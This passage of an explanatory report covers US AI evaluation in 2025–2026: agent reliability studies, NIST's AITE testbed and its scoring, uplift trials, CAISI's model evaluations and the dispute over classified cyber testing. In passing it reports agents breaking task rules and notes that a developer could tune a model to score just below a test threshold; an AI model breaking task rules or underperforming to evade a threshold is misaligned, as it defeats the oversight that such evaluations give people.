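The team ran each task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks raised predictability scores for nearly all agents.

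Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but merely rewording the instructions made many perform worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models did improve at estimating their own chances of success, and they broke fewer rules.

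The study is a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. It uses two benchmarks, a single agent design for each, and a language model to judge rule-breaking. Weighting consistency, robustness and predictability equally in the overall score is also a choice. An agent that fails every task counts as perfectly consistent, so the consistency score means little without the accuracy score. A model that solved nearly every task every time would also be consistent, so that part of the gap should close on tasks that models master. The objection applies most to the many tasks that agents complete on some attempts but not others.

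Evaluators could act on it with existing benchmarks, by running them repeatedly and varying the conditions. According to the Princeton University comment, the NIST draft mentions repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers wanted NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement. CAISI had said in advance that it did not plan to publish the comments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since referred evaluators to the Princeton study for advice on agent reliability.

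### Assessments built for a particular use

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for organisations that need to know how a system will perform in their own work. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft, NIST AI 200-2, has a four-stage procedure for turning an organisation's goals into "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The method is meant to work for anything from a statistical model to an agent. NIST took comments on the draft from 7 August to 6 October 2026.

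This approach follows NIST's 2021 proposal to work on methods in general, but it loses the comparability that a shared test such as TREC provides. If two hospitals each design their own assessment, both may learn something useful, but they can't assume that their scores mean the same thing.

### Uplift studies

Unlike a benchmark, which tests a model, an uplift study tests people who use one. Researchers typically assign participants at random to work with or without an AI system, then compare what the two groups accomplish. US AISI and UK AISI called for such studies after testing o1.

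Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is more direct evidence about novices than any exam score, but it does not establish that the models were no help. If a trial divides 153 people evenly and 5% of those without AI finish the work, AI would have to raise that share to about 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The trial would usually miss a doubling to 10%. If half of the people without AI finish, the share with AI would have to reach about 72% for the same chance of detection.

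The result also applies only to the models of its time. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' conversations with the models in the 2025 trial. One explanation for the lack of uplift had been that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. But the models had also frequently given incorrect advice, and models' advice on laboratory work had become more accurate by 2026. Participants with a newer model might therefore do better. Good advice does not supply practical skill, however, so only another trial could show whether they would.

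Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, points out that it is hard to draw lasting conclusions from randomised trials of AI because the technology changes quickly and more and more people already use it. As use spreads, a comparison group without AI becomes harder to find and less like ordinary working life.

One way round this is to compare two models instead. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR reported a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design measures progress between models, not the total effect of using AI, and a single programming task provides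 little evidence about other work.

NIST published draft guidance on such studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier documents used "AI". Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the guidance will not be final until at least a year after Hong and colleagues reported their trial.

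## Testbeds and access to models, 2025–2026

A benchmark score can also be too high because of contamination, which means that the model's training data contained test questions or close copies of them. This can happen unintentionally, because developers gather much of their training text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are public. If a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of question and also recalls the answers to a fifth of the benchmark from its training data, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, although its generalized accuracy is still 60%. Repeating the test will not expose the error, because the model recalls the same answers each time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science pointed out that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores, and suggested keeping the questions, the answers or both private.

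Sequestered data prevent contamination as long as nobody else obtains them. Keeping them secret is fairly simple when the evaluator has a copy of the model, as in NIST's face recognition tests. It is harder when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the evaluator must send the questions there.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it described as a "sequestered testbed environment" for researchers (NIST 2026). Government agencies supplied the photographs for the face recognition tests. AITE also invites outsiders to contribute data.

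A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model that works with NIST's programming interface. NIST runs each model on the hidden data and scores every model with the same metric. The data provider learns how leading models handle its problem without building a test, and the model provider can compare its model with others on data that none of them trained on. NIST protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is sensitive but not secret, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

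The public leaderboard gives each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty. NIST posts results for every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it, so a company cannot enter a model and then withhold a poor score.

NIST's road map for the programme (2026) has four phases. In the first, NIST accepts very few outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. It plans to add a small number in the second phase, mainly to widen the range of tasks, and a large number in the third. In the fourth, the programme would keep growing and adapt to new needs. The road map has no dates for these phases, which depend on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, full automation, and enough security to hold operational government data.

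The programme opened with three image tests:

- **Quantum dots.** These tiny semiconductor structures trap single electrons, and tuning them takes expert judgment. The model sees part of a diagram of a device's electrical response and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. The 641 reference answers come from an algorithm based on the physics, and four experts checked them.
- **Genome variants.** The model sees a picture of DNA sequencing data with a list of supposed genetic variants, and decides whether the whole list is correct. There are 10,000 trials, mostly from difficult regions of the genome.
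- **Public safety.** The model sees three frames from a video and answers yes or no to whether they show a public safety event. The 3,000 trials come from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance, which human annotators labelled.

The quantum dot metric is mean squared error. If the correct answer is certainly one dot and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7 and the other two options 0.1 and 0.2, its error is (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2²)/3, or about 0.05. A program that always gave each option a probability of one third would have an error of at most 0.22. The genome metric is the average of the rate at which the model accepts faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5.

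For public safety, NIST (2026) uses a detection cost function, which weights each type of error by its cost and by how often the chance to make it arises. A miss costs 1, a false alarm costs 20, and NIST assumes that an event is taking place 1% of the time:

cost = 1 × 0.01 × miss rate + 20 × 0.99 × false-alarm rate

A system that always answered "no" would miss everything and cost 0.01. Dividing by that figure gives the normalised cost:

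normalised cost = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

A score of 1 is therefore no better than ignoring the pictures. A system that caught every event but raised a false alarm in 1% of uneventful scenes would score 19.8. With only 3,000 trials, a single false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the score. The specification gives no reason for treating a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed emergency. If NIST swapped the two costs, the multiplier on the false-alarm rate would fall from 1,980 to about 5.

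AITE launched with results from one model, an open-source system from autumn 2025 that NIST calls Example Model 1. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives these scores, on which lower is better:

| Test | Trials | Example Model 1 (95% range) | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | at most 0.22 |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) | 0.50 |
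| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | 0.01 raw, 1 normalised |

The model did worse than uninformed guessing on the first two tests. NIST does not say whether the public safety score is raw or normalised. If it is raw, the model's error score was about seven times that of always answering "no". If it is normalised, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events. The model's other results suggest that the score is more likely raw.

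The evaluation period began in August 2026, and in mid-August the results page still listed only this model. NIST warned against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks because AITE has so few of either, but it thinks some generalisation may become possible when there are many more.

### Agreements with developers

The government gets access to the most capable models separately, through agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

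CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards. These versions are useful because evaluators can learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

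NIST has announced results for only a few of these evaluations. Most of the detailed results concern Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI can test such a model on its own servers without asking the developer for consent or showing it the questions. In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

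### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It had chosen the set in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks that suited a conclusion. Two of the nine were not public. CAISI had built PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation calls "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI (2026) reported these scores:

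| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
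| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. It treated the models as the students and used essentially the simple equation from AI 800-3. It weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field.

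On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI found that DeepSeek had caught up with GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier, and so put the lag at eight months.

DeepSeek had presented a smaller gap. CAISI read the company's own benchmark results as putting V4 level with American models about two months old. In its technical paper, the company acknowledged a longer lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check its own set-up. It also found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks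 where it could compare costs.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three benchmarks, each with a weakness, produced most of the gap. CAISI ran only part of the cyber benchmark on V4 and estimated the rest. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Epoch AI's index, which applies a similar statistical method to other benchmarks, puts the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months.

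The weighting supports part of this objection. Those three benchmarks carry half the total weight of the nine, because two of them are each the only test in their field. But dropping them would leave mainly saturated benchmarks, on which every model scores around 90% or more, and these could hide a real gap between models. The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 is a lesser problem, since CAISI applied the same rule to every model it compared.

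Brand and Lambert also criticised the simple agent that CAISI used for tasks requiring tools. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding programs, so a basic set-up may understate what the models can do. CAISI had kept the set-up the same to make results comparable. Brand thinks open models are closer to the best closed ones than Lambert does.

In software, V4 was only 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 16 behind on the unpublished PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, with gaps of 6 and 19 points, so V4's larger gap on PortBench may not be due to contamination. PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. A low score on a private test is a reason to suspect contamination, but to establish it an evaluator would need private questions that closely match the public ones.

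In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found the Chinese model level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. However, GLM-5.2 scored only 42% on PortBench, compared with 75% on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI has since evaluated its successor, GLM-5.3.

### The dispute over closed testing

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks and other advanced cyber work. A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standards and decides which models meet them.

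The White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing models on 1 August. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the White House described the framework only in general terms and did not disclose the metrics, the participating companies or the legal basis. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, had requested this information under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury and two White House offices for the information.

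Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get them, without any law from Congress. The government calls the framework voluntary. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is, because they do not know what happens to a company that declines.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

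There are good reasons to keep parts of such a process secret. Published questions would soon end up in training data. Attackers could learn from detailed results which model to use and for what. A developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Companies might stop handing over unreleased models if they could not rely on confidentiality.

Outsiders cannot check whether classified tests measure what they are supposed to. Like any other benchmark, a classified one can have wrong answers, too few questions or a badly chosen threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects in particular to the NSA director's double role, which leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

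The federation proposed that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also proposed that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

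Assessors of this kind could find technical errors without exposing the tests. They would be a weaker check on the government, since the Department of Defense funds them and the NSA belongs to that department. Most of the arguments for secrecy do not apply to the criteria for trusted partners or to much of the basic information about method, because publishing either would reveal no test questions. CAISI published PortBench scores, error margins and the formula for combining results while keeping the tasks private, and NIST's face recognition reports explain their metrics without releasing the photographs.

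### Sharing data, buying AI and agreeing on methods

Other agreements in 2026 aimed to involve more people in evaluation. In March CAISI began a research project with OpenMined to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. OpenMined is a non-profit that writes software for computing on data held by another organisation. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists intellectual property, data protection and national security as possible reasons for confidentiality. If the methods work, a hospital could let outsiders test a model on patient records without giving them the records. This would be close to the secured access that the 2019 plan called for, but so far the project is only a research agreement, not a service that researchers can use.

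The same month, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems through its USAi platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announces plans for guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. The 2019 plan aimed to use procurement to draw suppliers into testing. This agreement gives buyers better ways to test, but it does not require suppliers to submit to any particular benchmark.

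The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first areas of agreement on automated tests in February 2026, after a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego. In later guidance, the network advises evaluators to read test questions themselves where possible, compare automated marking with human judgments on a representative sample, and record any prompt changes between runs and their effects. Evaluators in different countries can follow these practices without sharing secret data, though the network cannot compel anyone to follow them. CAISI also said it would use the network to advocate for American interests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

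### From CAISI to CAISSI

CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence. The government's change of term followed a September executive order, which Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) discusses. By 30 September, NIST had also retitled its main AI web page with the new term.

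Federal documents now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than the best human experts. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the government's term more aspirational than accurate. Because the federal usage covers all AI, including Example Model 1, which did worse than guessing on two of AITE's three tests, the term's appearance in the title of a test or guideline is no evidence of how capable the systems are.
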